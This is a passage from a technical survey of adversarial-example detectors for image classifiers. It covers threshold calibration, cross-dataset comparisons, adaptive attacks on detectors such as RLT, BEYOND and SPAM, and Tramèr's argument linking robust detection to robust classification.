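where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags any input that scores above it.

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rank is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$. A new clean score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

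A 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 clean scores, and the 0.1% target needed when attacks are rare requires at least 999. With fewer, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, so the detector can never raise an alarm.

The 5% is an average over all the clean sets a defender might have drawn. For sets of 99, the true FPR has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. SAEgis sets its threshold on 100 clean images for a target of 2%, which by this rule puts the threshold at the 99th-lowest score. One in twenty such sets would give a true FPR above 4.7%, so the paper's claim that the procedure ensures a rate of at most 2% is too strong.

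#### Exchangeability

The rule assumes that the calibration scores and the new clean score are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Random draws from a single pool of images meet this condition. The condition fails if, for example, an app starts compressing its users' photographs after calibration. *Learning to Verify* (2026) mentions sequential statistical testing, which updates the evidence as inputs arrive, as one way to deal with violations.

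Even when the assumption holds, the rule controls only the overall FPR. If 90% of clean inputs are photographs with an FPR of 2% and the rest are drawings with an FPR of 32%, the overall rate is still 5%. The rule also does not guarantee that the detector catches many attacks, since even a random score would meet the target.

### RLT's false alarms before and after a shift

Yun and colleagues tested the rule on RLT with CIFAR-10. They used 40,000 clean images to train RLT's networks and transformations, another 5,000 to put its two scores on the same scale, and 5,000 more to set the threshold. On a final 5,000 clean images, RLT raised 279 false alarms, an FPR of 5.58% against a nominal 5%. Chance differences in FPR between the last two groups have a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, so chance could plausibly explain the excess.

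Smaller calibration sets gave less reliable thresholds. With 100 images, the FPR had a standard deviation of 2.00 percentage points, and one set in twenty gave an FPR above 8.3%. With 1,000 images, these figures fell to 0.59 points and 6.2%.

Yun and colleagues then altered the clean images without attacking them. They measured the FPR with the original threshold, and again after setting a new threshold on clean images altered the same way.

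| Change to the clean images | FPR, original threshold | FPR, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |
| Added noise (Gaussian) | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Blur (Gaussian) | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Changed brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Changed contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |

Recalibrating only the threshold brought every false-alarm rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%. But a higher threshold also lets more attacks through, and this test measured only false alarms.

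A related test suggests how much detection falls when the threshold is set on more kinds of image. The test combined LT with amplification, which requires the clean original. With a threshold set on cropped images alone, the detector caught 96% of attacks but wrongly flagged 27% of flipped images and 22% of noisy ones. With a threshold set on all three kinds, it caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 5.6% of each kind.

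Recalibration also requires inputs that the defender knows to be clean, because a sudden rise in alarms could mean either that users have started sending pixelated photographs or that an attack has begun. Suppose a defender resets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1% of recent inputs, but attacks make up the highest-scoring 5%. The new threshold will then let most similar attacks through.

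### Thresholds set on the fitting data

A threshold can be badly wrong even if the clean data never change. In July, Borji (2026) reported an extreme case in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, using a Mahalanobis detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class. The attack was unusual because it changed the images visibly but left the classifier's label correct, though the calibration error doesn't depend on the kind of attack.

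With the threshold set on the same clean images used to compute the covariance matrices, the detector flagged every altered image, including those designed to evade Mahalanobis detectors, but it also flagged 77% of new clean images. When Borji set the threshold on separate clean images, the false positive rate fell to about 4%, but the detector missed all of the images designed for evasion.

The error arises because each image used in fitting pulls the class mean towards itself and widens the covariance in its own direction, which makes its distance too short. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, each with 512 activations that follow a bell curve. The squared distance then averages 512 for the images used in fitting and about 571 for new ones. A threshold of about 563 would flag only 5% of the fitting images but nearly 60% of new clean ones. With one covariance matrix fitted to 50,000 images,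 the same calculation gives an FPR of about 7%.

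## How detection rates vary across datasets, attacks and models

A defender can keep false alarms near a chosen rate by recalibrating the threshold, but the share of attacks caught may still vary widely with the dataset, the attack or the classifier. This variation is hard to measure from separate papers, because each tends to test its own detector on its own attacked images. Comparisons that run several detectors on the same images are more informative.

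The 2021 review by Aldahdooh and colleagues is an early experimental comparison of detectors. Earlier surveys had sorted detectors into types without testing them, and an experimental study led by Carlini had broken ten detectors without comparing how well they worked. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, using white-box, black-box and grey-box attacks. They define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the training data but not the network, and so attacks a substitute network in the hope that the same images will fool the real one. They published their code so that others could add detectors.

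The review also notes that attacks aimed at a particular wrong class usually need larger perturbations, and succeed less often, than attacks that accept any wrong class. Two "PGD" test sets may therefore differ in difficulty if only one uses targeted attacks. Many of the detectors in the preceding sections are newer than the review, so its rankings are now mainly of historical interest.

### Seven rival detectors on two datasets

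Yun and colleagues compared RLT with seven other methods on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. Three of these, DKNN, LID and the detector by Hu and colleagues, appeared in earlier sections. kNN is a simpler version of DKNN that looks up neighbours in only one layer. A method by Mao and colleagues was designed to remove perturbations rather than detect them. The other two are LNG and BEYOND.

LNG stands for latent neighbourhood graph. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, built it as follows:

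1. Store the last-hidden-layer activations of a set of clean reference images (5,000 for CIFAR-10) and of an attacked copy of each.
2. For a new image, find its five nearest neighbours among the stored images, and the five nearest neighbours of each of those.
3. Connect the images into a graph, with weights that depend on the distances between them.
4. Classify the graph with a neural network trained on clean and attacked images.

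LNG therefore depends on the training attack twice, through the stored neighbours and through the network that judges the graph.

BEYOND, described in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), needs no attacked images. It makes 50 altered copies of each input, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. It then runs the input and the copies through a separate network, which was trained without labels to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. BEYOND flags the input if too few copies get the label that the target classifier gave the original, or if the copies' activations differ too much from the original's.

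The table gives the AUROC. Where there are two figures, the first is with the attack included among the training attacks and the second is without it.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.595 | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| kNN | 0.618 | 0.545 | 0.734 | 0.516 | 0.511 |
| LID | 0.736 → 0.711 | 0.680 → 0.613 | 0.859 → 0.662 | 0.992 → 0.903 | 0.981 → 0.526 |
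| Hu and colleagues | 0.845 | 0.586 | 0.958 | 0.726 | 0.860 |
| Mao and colleagues | 0.953 | 0.826 | 0.858 | – | – |
| LNG | 0.999 → 0.985 | 0.914 → 0.631 | 0.988 → 0.947 | 0.995 → 0.969 | 0.984 → 0.896 |
| BEYOND | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.963 |

Against PGD on ImageNet, LID ranks second of the six detectors when PGD is a training attack and fifth when it isn't. BEYOND's score is the same in both cases, but its rank rises from third to first.

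The size of the drop for a given detector varies by dataset, so a detector that generalises well to new attacks on one dataset may not do so on another. Against PGD, LID loses 0.46 on ImageNet but only 0.07 on CIFAR-10, where it was already weak. LNG loses more on CIFAR-10 (0.28) than on ImageNet (0.09).

The rankings also change with the dataset. Hu and colleagues' detector is far better than DKNN against FGSM on CIFAR-10, but clearly worse on ImageNet. The classifier also changed, from ResNet-110 to DenseNet-121, so the images may not be the cause. Separating the two effects would require testing both kinds of network on both datasets.

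Comparing the FGSM and PGD columns can also be misleading. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD, so PGD may look harder to detect partly because its perturbations were smaller.

#### Which figures came from new runs

The LNG figures appear to be copied from LNG's original paper. The project page for *Be Your Own Neighborhood* has a comparison with the same CIFAR-10 classifier and budgets, and according to a note there, LNG's code is not public and its data "comes from its report". LNG is also the only detector in Yun and colleagues' tables without a standard deviation over five runs. The standard deviations for the others suggest that those detectors were rerun.

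LNG may therefore have been tested on different attacked images from the other detectors, made against a different copy of the classifier. This affects comparisons between LNG and the other detectors more than it affects the drop from seen to unseen attacks, which comes from one set of experiments. Abusnaina and colleagues tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With that many clean and attacked images, an AUROC near 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.012, so chance can't explain a drop of 0.28.

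DKNN, kNN, Hu and Mao each have identical seen and unseen figures. Yun and colleagues list all four as needing adversarial examples, and Abusnaina and colleagues trained their own versions of the first three on such examples, so changing the training attack should have changed the results at least slightly. The most likely explanation is that the same results appear in both halves of the table. If so, these four rows don't show how well the detectors generalise.

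### Response profiles of vision-language models

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (October 2026) tested transfer between attacks more systematically in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. They used models like CLIP, which turn images and texts into vectors and measure how well they match. Such a model classifies a photograph by comparing it with a text like "a photo of a frog" for every class. The attacker tries to make a wrong text match best.

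The detector compares the same photograph with 70 other texts, which cover animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. If the image and text vectors have length 1, each similarity $s_i$ is their dot product. The response profile summarises the 70 similarities in 43 numbers:

- 28 describe the seven categories, with the sum of the positive similarities, the mean, the standard deviation and the maximum for each.
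- Two measure how evenly the response is spread over the categories and how far the strongest category leads.
- Eight describe how consistently related texts respond, including after smoothing.
- Two give the Mahalanobis distance from clean images for the two strongest categories.
- Two measure how much the response changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast.
- One is the length of the image vector. (As the formula is written, this would always be 1, because the vector has already been rescaled.)

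One of the eight consistency features is the graph energy,

$$E_G = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(s_i-s_j)^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is large if texts $i$ and $j$ have similar meanings and zero if they are unrelated. Suppose two texts about dogs have a weight of 0.9 and similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 to a clean image. They add 0.00009 to the energy. If an attack lowers the second similarity to 0.17, they add 0.0109, about 120 times as much.

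A small neural network flags an image based on its profile. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the network on PGD and tested it, without retraining, on MI-FGSM, Flow, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. MI-FGSM is a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Flow bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

The table shows the AUROC averaged over nine combinations of three datasets (CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs) and three image networks. The last column shows the results for a much simpler detector that uses only the classifier's highest class probability.

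| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD | PGD-trained, range | Highest probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.924 to 0.995 | 0.873 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.904 to 0.987 | 0.781 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.901 to 0.966 | 0.853 |
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.922 to 0.998 | 0.939 |

These losses are much smaller than the worst losses for LID and LNG. Still, some of the unseen attacks closely resemble the training attack. MI-FGSM follows the same gradients as PGD under the same budget, and the Tiny-ImageNet test labelled AutoAttack used a 20-step iterative attack instead of the standard set of four attacks. Carlini–Wagner and Flow are better tests of transfer, and the profile's largest loss was on Flow.

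An AUROC of 0.90 also leaves many attacks undetected. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report TPRs only for PGD on CIFAR-10 with one of the image networks, where the full profile caught 92.9% of attacks at a 5% FPR. If we assume that the scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, we can predict these TPRs from the AUROCs to within about a percentage point. If that also holds for the other attacks, the worst result in the table, an AUROC of 0.90, corresponds to a TPR of about 57% at the same FPR.

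On Tiny-ImageNet, with an image network called ViT-B/16, the simple detector scored higher than the PGD-trained profile against all four attacks. For every attack except Flow, it also beat the profile trained on that attack. On STL-10 with the same network, its AUROC was only 0.63 to 0.88, while the PGD-trained profile reached 0.92 to 0.99. The profile seems useful mainly because its performance is more consistent. It is slower, taking about 29 milliseconds per image compared with 6 for the simple detector.

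### Moving a detector to another network

The same two researchers built *GraphRectify*, the method described earlier for adapting an activation-based detector to a new classifier. In their tests, also from October 2026, simply attaching the old detector to the new classifier did not work. The average AUROC was 0.299, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier and 0.877 for GraphRectify.

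*GraphRectify* attributes this below-chance result to the mismatch between the two networks' activations. The attacks probably contributed too, because every attack in these tests tried to lower the detector's score as well as fool the classifier. An attacker who can easily lower the score will bring the AUROC below chance. Reversing the old detector's score wouldn't fix this, because the attacker would then raise the original score instead.

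The benefit of GraphRectify depended heavily on the dataset and on how much data the defender had for the new classifier. The table gives the AUROC first for training from scratch and then for GraphRectify.

| Dataset | 1% of the data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.867, 0.826 | 0.916, 0.943 | 0.888, 0.932 |
| STL-10 | 0.727, 0.564 | 0.821, 0.819 | 0.840, 0.870 |
| SVHN | 0.771, 0.903 | 0.830, 0.947 | 0.821, 0.954 |

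GraphRectify did barely better than chance with 1% of the STL-10 data, which is only about 90 images. On SVHN, it was ahead at every amount of data.

The detectors trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did worse with all the data than with a tenth of it, possibly because they did not train for long enough. Training on CIFAR-10 consisted of five passes, each with at most 20 batches of 128 images, so a detector trained on no more than 12,800 of the 42,000 images available. GraphRectify had the same limit, but its graph network had already been trained on the old classifier. Longer training might therefore narrow GraphRectify's lead over the detectors trained from scratch.

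GraphRectify's improvement over training from scratch also varied with the choice of network. It was 0.017 when ResNet-18 replaced ResNet-34, 0.024 for the reverse change, and 0.069 when MobileNetV2 replaced ResNet-18. All three networks are convolutional, so the tests don't cover a change to a vision transformer.

Removing either GraphRectify's correction or its access to the old classifier's activations lowered the average AUROC to 0.819, below that of a detector trained from scratch, so reusing the old graph network was not enough on its own.

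### Why published rates are hard to compare

The perturbation budget can change a detection rate more than the choice of detector does. If an attack at 16/255 shifts a normally distributed score by 3 standard deviations, the TPR is 91% at a 5% FPR. If the shift is proportional to the budget, an attack at 8/255 shifts the score by 1.5 standard deviations, and the TPR drops to 44% at the same FPR. The tests in this section used budgets from 0.02 to 0.05 (about 5/255 to 13/255).

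Two tests with the same perturbation budget aren't equivalent if their images differ in size. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, an attack's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. Going from 32 by 32 colour images to 224 by 224 multiplies the number of values by 49, which raises the advantage from a factor of 55 to a factor of 388. An attacker can therefore fool a classifier of large images with a fainter change, but a detector also has many more values to check for that change.

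Tests on the same dataset can use different image sizes. STL-10 photographs are 96 by 96 pixels, but the GraphRectify tests used copies shrunk to 32 by 32, a ninth as many pixels. Their STL-10 results therefore aren't directly comparable with results on the full-size images.

Researchers also differ in which clean images they keep. Abusnaina and colleagues discarded every image that the classifier got wrong, which removed roughly 7% of the clean images for CIFAR-10 and 25% for ImageNet. In Katzir and Elovici's tests, misclassified images were much more likely than others to cause false alarms. Discarding them probably makes a detector look better, especially on ImageNet.

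BEYOND illustrates why a harder dataset can increase false alarms. In the 2022 version of the method, the target classifier was 80.9% accurate on ImageNet and the separate network 68.3%, so the two must disagree on at least 12.6% of clean photographs. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were 91.5% and 90.7%, so the minimum disagreement was under 1%. He and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of clean images on both datasets, but on ImageNet it has to allow more disagreement, so an attack can cause more disagreement without being detected.

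The tables comparing these detectors give the AUROC but not the TPR at a low FPR. Against PGD on ImageNet, BEYOND's AUROC is 0.10 higher than that of Hu and colleagues' detector. If each detector's scores for clean and adversarial images were normally distributed with equal variance, the TPR at a 1% FPR would be 58% for BEYOND and 21% for Hu and colleagues' detector, but the actual gap is unknown.

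### AmI and the missing clean inputs

AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability") is a 2018 detector of adversarial examples for face recognition. It finds units in the network that respond to features people recognise, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then makes a second version of the network with these units strengthened and most others weakened. If the two versions identify a face as different people, AmI flags the image, on the theory that the original decision relied on something other than recognisable features.

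Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, retested an earlier detection method and found that its original test set contained only adversarial examples, so the original test couldn't reveal any false alarms.

They also couldn't reproduce the published results with the default settings. AmI replaces the value $v$ of a recognisable-feature unit with

$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1-e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v,$$

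where $\epsilon$ is 1.15, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of such units' values and $\min$ is their minimum. The default for $\beta$ is 60. A unit 4 standard deviations above the minimum is then multiplied by about 1.21. With $\beta = 8$ the factor is 1.54, and with $\beta = 5$ it is 1.70. A smaller $\beta$ thus changes the network more, which makes the two versions more likely to disagree about any image, attacked or not.

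| Attack | Published detection rate | Rate at $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, two versions | 97% and 98% | 19% and 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, two versions | 85% | 36% and 44% | 19 and 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the published rates came from tuning $\beta$. This is plausible, but matching the rates doesn't prove it. If detection rises steadily as $\beta$ falls, some value of $\beta$ will reproduce almost any rate between the extremes.

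By their counts, AmI at $\beta = 5$ flagged all 1,320 Carlini–Wagner images that had fooled the face recogniser, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the recogniser still labelled correctly. At the default setting, it flagged only 10 of 4,251 correctly labelled images. An attacker had altered these images too, so the 92% isn't strictly an FPR on clean inputs. But AmI flags an image when two networks disagree, and a setting that makes them disagree so often on correctly labelled faces would probably make them disagree often on unaltered ones too.

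The result at $\beta = 5$ depends heavily on how failed attacks are counted. The TPR on successful attacks alone is 100%. If all 6,705 images count as attacks, including the 80% that failed, the detection rate is 93%. If the failed attacks, which the model still labels correctly, count as negatives and both groups get equal weight, the accuracy is 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Only 13 of the 4,264 images in the test at $\beta = 60$ had fooled the recogniser, which is too few to give a good estimate of the TPR for comparison. Changing $\beta$ doesn't affect the original recogniser, so the two tests must have used rather different images.

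The outcome also depended on the software. The face recogniser correctly labelled an altered image of one person on Windows with the PyTorch library, but mislabelled it on a Mac with PyTorch and on Linux with the Caffe library. Ma and Ye suspect that differences between the pretrained versions of the recogniser are partly responsible. They list at most four successful attacks per system, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

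## What happens when the attacker knows the features

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. They show that a feature reacts to the perturbations those attacks produce. For security, the feature would have to react to every perturbation within the budget that fools the classifier, because an attacker who knows the feature can search for one it does not react to.

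With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can take up to 17 levels, so an attacker can choose from about $10^{3780}$ altered versions of the image, and a PGD test covers one of them.

Suppose a classifier labels an image a lorry when the sum of two activations exceeds 10, and a detector raises an alarm when the second activation exceeds 5. A clean image of a frog has activations of 3 and 3. An attack that raises both to 5.1 changes the label to lorry, but it also sets off the alarm. If every attack in the test set raises both activations equally, the detection rate is 100%. But an attacker who knows which feature the detector uses can raise only the first activation, to 7.1, which also changes the label to lorry and leaves the second at 3. Li and Li abandoned their principal-component detector because of this weakness.

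Since 2017, researchers have defeated many published detectors with attacks designed specifically against them, as Tramèr notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021).

### RLT, BEYOND and SPAM

Yun and colleagues tested RLT, which combines reconstruction errors in the hidden layers with the stability of the prediction, against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. They measured system robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier gets right or the detector catches. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, it was between 20.7% and 23.4%, compared with 99.3% against ordinary PGD with the same classifier and budget.

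Accepting more false alarms helps, but even at an FPR of 50%, RLT's system robust accuracy was only 69% to 75%.

Yun and colleagues ran a second kind of adaptive attack and compared the results with those of other detectors. These included BEYOND, which checks whether altered copies of an image get the same label, and SPAM, which counts patterns of differences between neighbouring pixels.

| Detector | Budget 0.01, 5% FPR | Budget 8/255, 5% FPR | Budget 8/255, 50% FPR |
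|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.4% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

BEYOND and SPAM both did worse in the last column than a detector that flags half of all inputs at random, which would score at least 50%.

Liu and colleagues argued that an attacker couldn't directly target their steganalysis detector because it isn't a neural network. The SPAM figures are strong evidence against this. CIFAR-10 images are too small for SPAM to work well even against attackers who don't know about it, so larger photographs might give a less extreme result. But the argument has a more basic flaw, which is that gradients are only one way for an attacker to find changes that lower the detector's score.

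Each of these percentages is an upper limit on the detector's security, since a better attack can only lower it. RLT's figure is 33.7% under the second attack but at most 23.4% under the first, and a defender should use the lower one.

The choice of attack can reverse a comparison between features. RLT combines a recovery score, RT, with a logit score, LT. At an FPR of 50%, the first attack left RLT at 69% and RT alone at 76%, which would suggest dropping LT. The second attack left RLT at 81% but RT alone at 56%. If we take the lower result for each detector, RLT is best at 69%, compared with 56% for RT and 46% for LT.

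#### With a hardened classifier

RLT did far better when Yun and colleagues paired it with a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Under the first attack, again at 8/255 and a 5% FPR, the system's robust accuracy was between 93.3% and 93.6%.

Much of this gain probably comes from the classifier. At a false positive rate of 25%, RLT scored 44% to 54% and BEYOND scored 19% without the hardened classifier. With it, RLT scored 94% to 95% and BEYOND scored 93%, so most of RLT's lead disappeared. The result also varies between classifiers. In a separate adaptive test, three hardened classifiers resisted 7%, 13% and 56% of attacks on their own, and 77%, 75% and 83% with the detector.

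### Batches of inputs

USAD tests a batch of inputs together, using the spread of their activations (variance discrepancy) and their sensitivity to noise (PCD). Zhou and colleagues attacked each measure separately and then both together, knowing exactly how they worked. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm on CIFAR-10 at a 5% significance level and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Test | 10 inputs, unaware attacker | 10 inputs, informed attacker | 50 inputs, informed attacker |
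|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| PCD | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 100% |

Variance discrepancy accounted for most of USAD's success against standard attacks, but it was the easier measure to evade for an attacker who knew the features. A defender who kept only the feature that did best in the standard tests would therefore have kept the one more vulnerable to such an attacker.

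If the two measures had raised alarms independently at the rates in the middle column, at least one would have flagged about 50% of the ten-input batches. USAD flagged 82%. The attacker probably found it harder to keep both measures normal at once than to keep just one normal, although an attack poorly suited to the combined score would give the same result.

The test favoured USAD in two ways. The budget was half that in the main RLT tests, and every input in the batch was adversarial. USAD was much weaker on mostly clean batches, even against unaware attackers, and an informed attacker can send adversarial inputs only rarely.

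### A verifier trained against informed attackers

*Learning to Verify*, a November 2026 paper from the researchers behind GraphRectify, accounts for informed attackers during training. The method leaves the target classifier unchanged and adds a verifier, a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. The developers repeatedly generate images that fool the classifier and are difficult for the current verifier, then train the verifier to give those images their original labels.

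The detector's score for an image $x$ is

$$A(x) = 1 - p_v\big(\hat y(x)\big),$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the class that the target classifier predicts and $p_v$ is the verifier's probability for that class. If the classifier labels an attacked frog as a lorry and the verifier gives "lorry" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. Each predicted class has its own threshold, which the developers set on clean images for an FPR of about 5%.

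The method also records an activation signature for each class, which consists of the typical values of up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine images of the class from attacked images that the classifier mistakes for it. The signatures are used only to make the training attacks more convincing, by making the attacked images resemble the wrong class inside the network, so the finished detector doesn't need them.

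The table shows the results when the attacker knew both networks. The $L_\infty$ budget was 8/255, and the $L_2$ budget was 3.0.

| Dataset | AUROC, $L_\infty$ | TPR at 5% FPR, $L_\infty$ | Attacks accepted, $L_\infty$ | Attacks accepted, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 38.8% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 0.808 | 41.7% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 0.799 | 46.9% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The detector accepted more than half of the $L_\infty$ attacks. Detectors based on four simpler scores, including the classifier's highest probability and a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations, accepted between 97% and 100% of the attacks aimed directly at them. Two kinds of $L_\infty$ attack that the developers left out of training gave nearly the same results as the one they included.

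The size of the budget may partly explain the $L_2$ results, which look like a failure to generalise to another kind of perturbation. Spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, an $L_2$ distance of 3.0 changes each value by about 14/255, well above the 8/255 used in training. Over a full-size STL-10 photograph, it changes each value by only about 5/255. If the developers used STL-10 at full size, this would help explain why the verifier did better on STL-10.

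On CIFAR-10, removing the training on informed attacks lowered the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010, and the detector accepted 99.8% of attacks. Removing the signatures slightly improved detection on CIFAR-10, raising the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.832 in the main comparison, although the signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images.

The verifier's advantage therefore comes from learning to label attacked images correctly, as an adversarially trained classifier does. This suggests that detecting adversarial examples may be closely related to classifying them correctly, and Tramèr proves that in one sense it is.

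### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either gives an image a label or rejects it. Take a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$. The system is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts $x$ and labels it $y$.
- It either rejects or labels as $y$ every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

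The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything. The theorem is that if a system that can reject inputs is robust on, say, 90% of images at distance $\varepsilon$, one can build from it a classifier that never rejects and labels at least 90% of images correctly under any attack of size up to $\varepsilon/2$.

The new classifier runs the system on its input $z$ and returns the system's label if the system accepts $z$. If the system rejects $z$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

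The proof shows that the search always gives the right answer for an image $x$ on which the system is robust:

1. An attacker changes $x$ into $z$, which lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.
2. If the system accepts $z$, it must label it $y$, because $z$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
3. If the system rejects $z$, the search can't come back empty. The original image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, and the system accepts it.
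4. The search may find some other accepted image $z'$ before it finds $x$. But $z'$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, and $z$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so $z'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
5. The system accepts $z'$, so by the second condition it must label it $y$.

With an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, for example, the attacker may raise a pixel from 120 to 124. The search may raise it by another 4, to 128, which is still within 8 of the original value.

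Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects clean images near a border between classes, so its accuracy on clean images may be no better than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

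#### What the slow classifier costs

The search makes the new classifier too slow to use in practice. For a 32-by-32 colour image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 9 levels, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ candidates. No known method reliably finds an accepted image without checking an impractical number of them, because a neural network's output doesn't vary in a simple way with its input.

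The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, so the theorem is a useful check on published detection rates. Robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images, but far less on new images. If a detector's published rate implies a slow classifier much better than any known one, then either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough in classification, or the rate won't hold against stronger attacks.

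The theorem doesn't show which of these is true. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation during classification could make a model more robust. The argument therefore gives reason to doubt a very high rate but doesn't disprove it.

#### Applying the check to published detectors

Most papers report an FPR and a detection rate instead of robustness in this sense. Tramèr converts them with

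$$\text{share of images handled robustly} \ \ge\ 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR} - e,$$

where FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses and $e$ is the classifier's error rate on clean images. One CIFAR-10 detector had an FPR of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and used a classifier with a 5% error rate, which implies at least 56%. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of managed 10% at half the distance.

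In all, 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The table shows six detectors from earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 99% or more | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 43% or more | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 81% or more | 59% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | 66% or more | 79% |
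| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 67% or more | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 76% or more | 30% |

Only the log-odds test passes the check. Many of the 14 papers tested only a fixed set of attacks, which Tramèr treats as an approximation of the worst case. The comparison shows that the rates those papers measured are unlikely to hold against every attack within the budget, though they may be accurate for the attacks tested.

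### Is RLT's 93% plausible?

RLT's detection rate against ordinary PGD shows how the check works. At a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, the detector missed 0.7% of attacks, and the classifier got 7.5% of clean images wrong. If PGD were the worst possible attack, these figures would imply a slow classifier with about 87% accuracy at 4/255. The best result Tramèr cites for that budget in 2022, without extra training data, is about 79%. That gap would have been a reason to doubt the PGD detection rate before the adaptive tests lowered it to 21–23%.

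The 93% for RLT with a hardened classifier can't be compared directly with the 79%, because it is a system robust accuracy. That measure leaves out images the classifier gets wrong before any attack and doesn't count false alarms as errors. Tramèr counts both as errors.

Let $a$ be the hardened classifier's accuracy on clean images. The comparable figure is at most $0.93a$, and could be as low as $0.93a - 0.05$ if every false alarm falls on an image that the system would otherwise handle robustly. If $a$ is 80%, the figure is at most 74%, so the claim passes the check. If $a$ is 92%, close to the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, the figure is between 81% and 86%, which would beat the 2022 record. The value of $a$ above which the claim fails the check is between 85% and 90%. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, so the claim may well pass, and any improvement in classifiers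 since 2022 would make the check easier to pass.

The system's score of 93% is plausible but may be too high. It comes from an attack that had to beat a hardened classifier and a detector at once, and the attack may have been poor at handling both. Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks on the detector as future work. Until someone tries them, 93% is best read as an upper limit, and the 75% to 83% from the separate test is a reason to expect a lower score.

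### Conflicts between the attacker's goals

A detector would be hard to evade if any change that fooled the classifier also made the feature abnormal. Yun and colleagues looked for such a conflict in 1,000 successful PGD examples. For each one, they compared the direction of pixel changes that would most strengthen the misclassification with the direction that would most reduce the RT part of the detector's score, and then did the same for LT. The table gives the median cosine similarities, where −1 means the directions are exactly opposite.

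| Images | Misclassification and lower RT | Misclassification and lower LT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| PGD examples | −0.76 | 0.09 |

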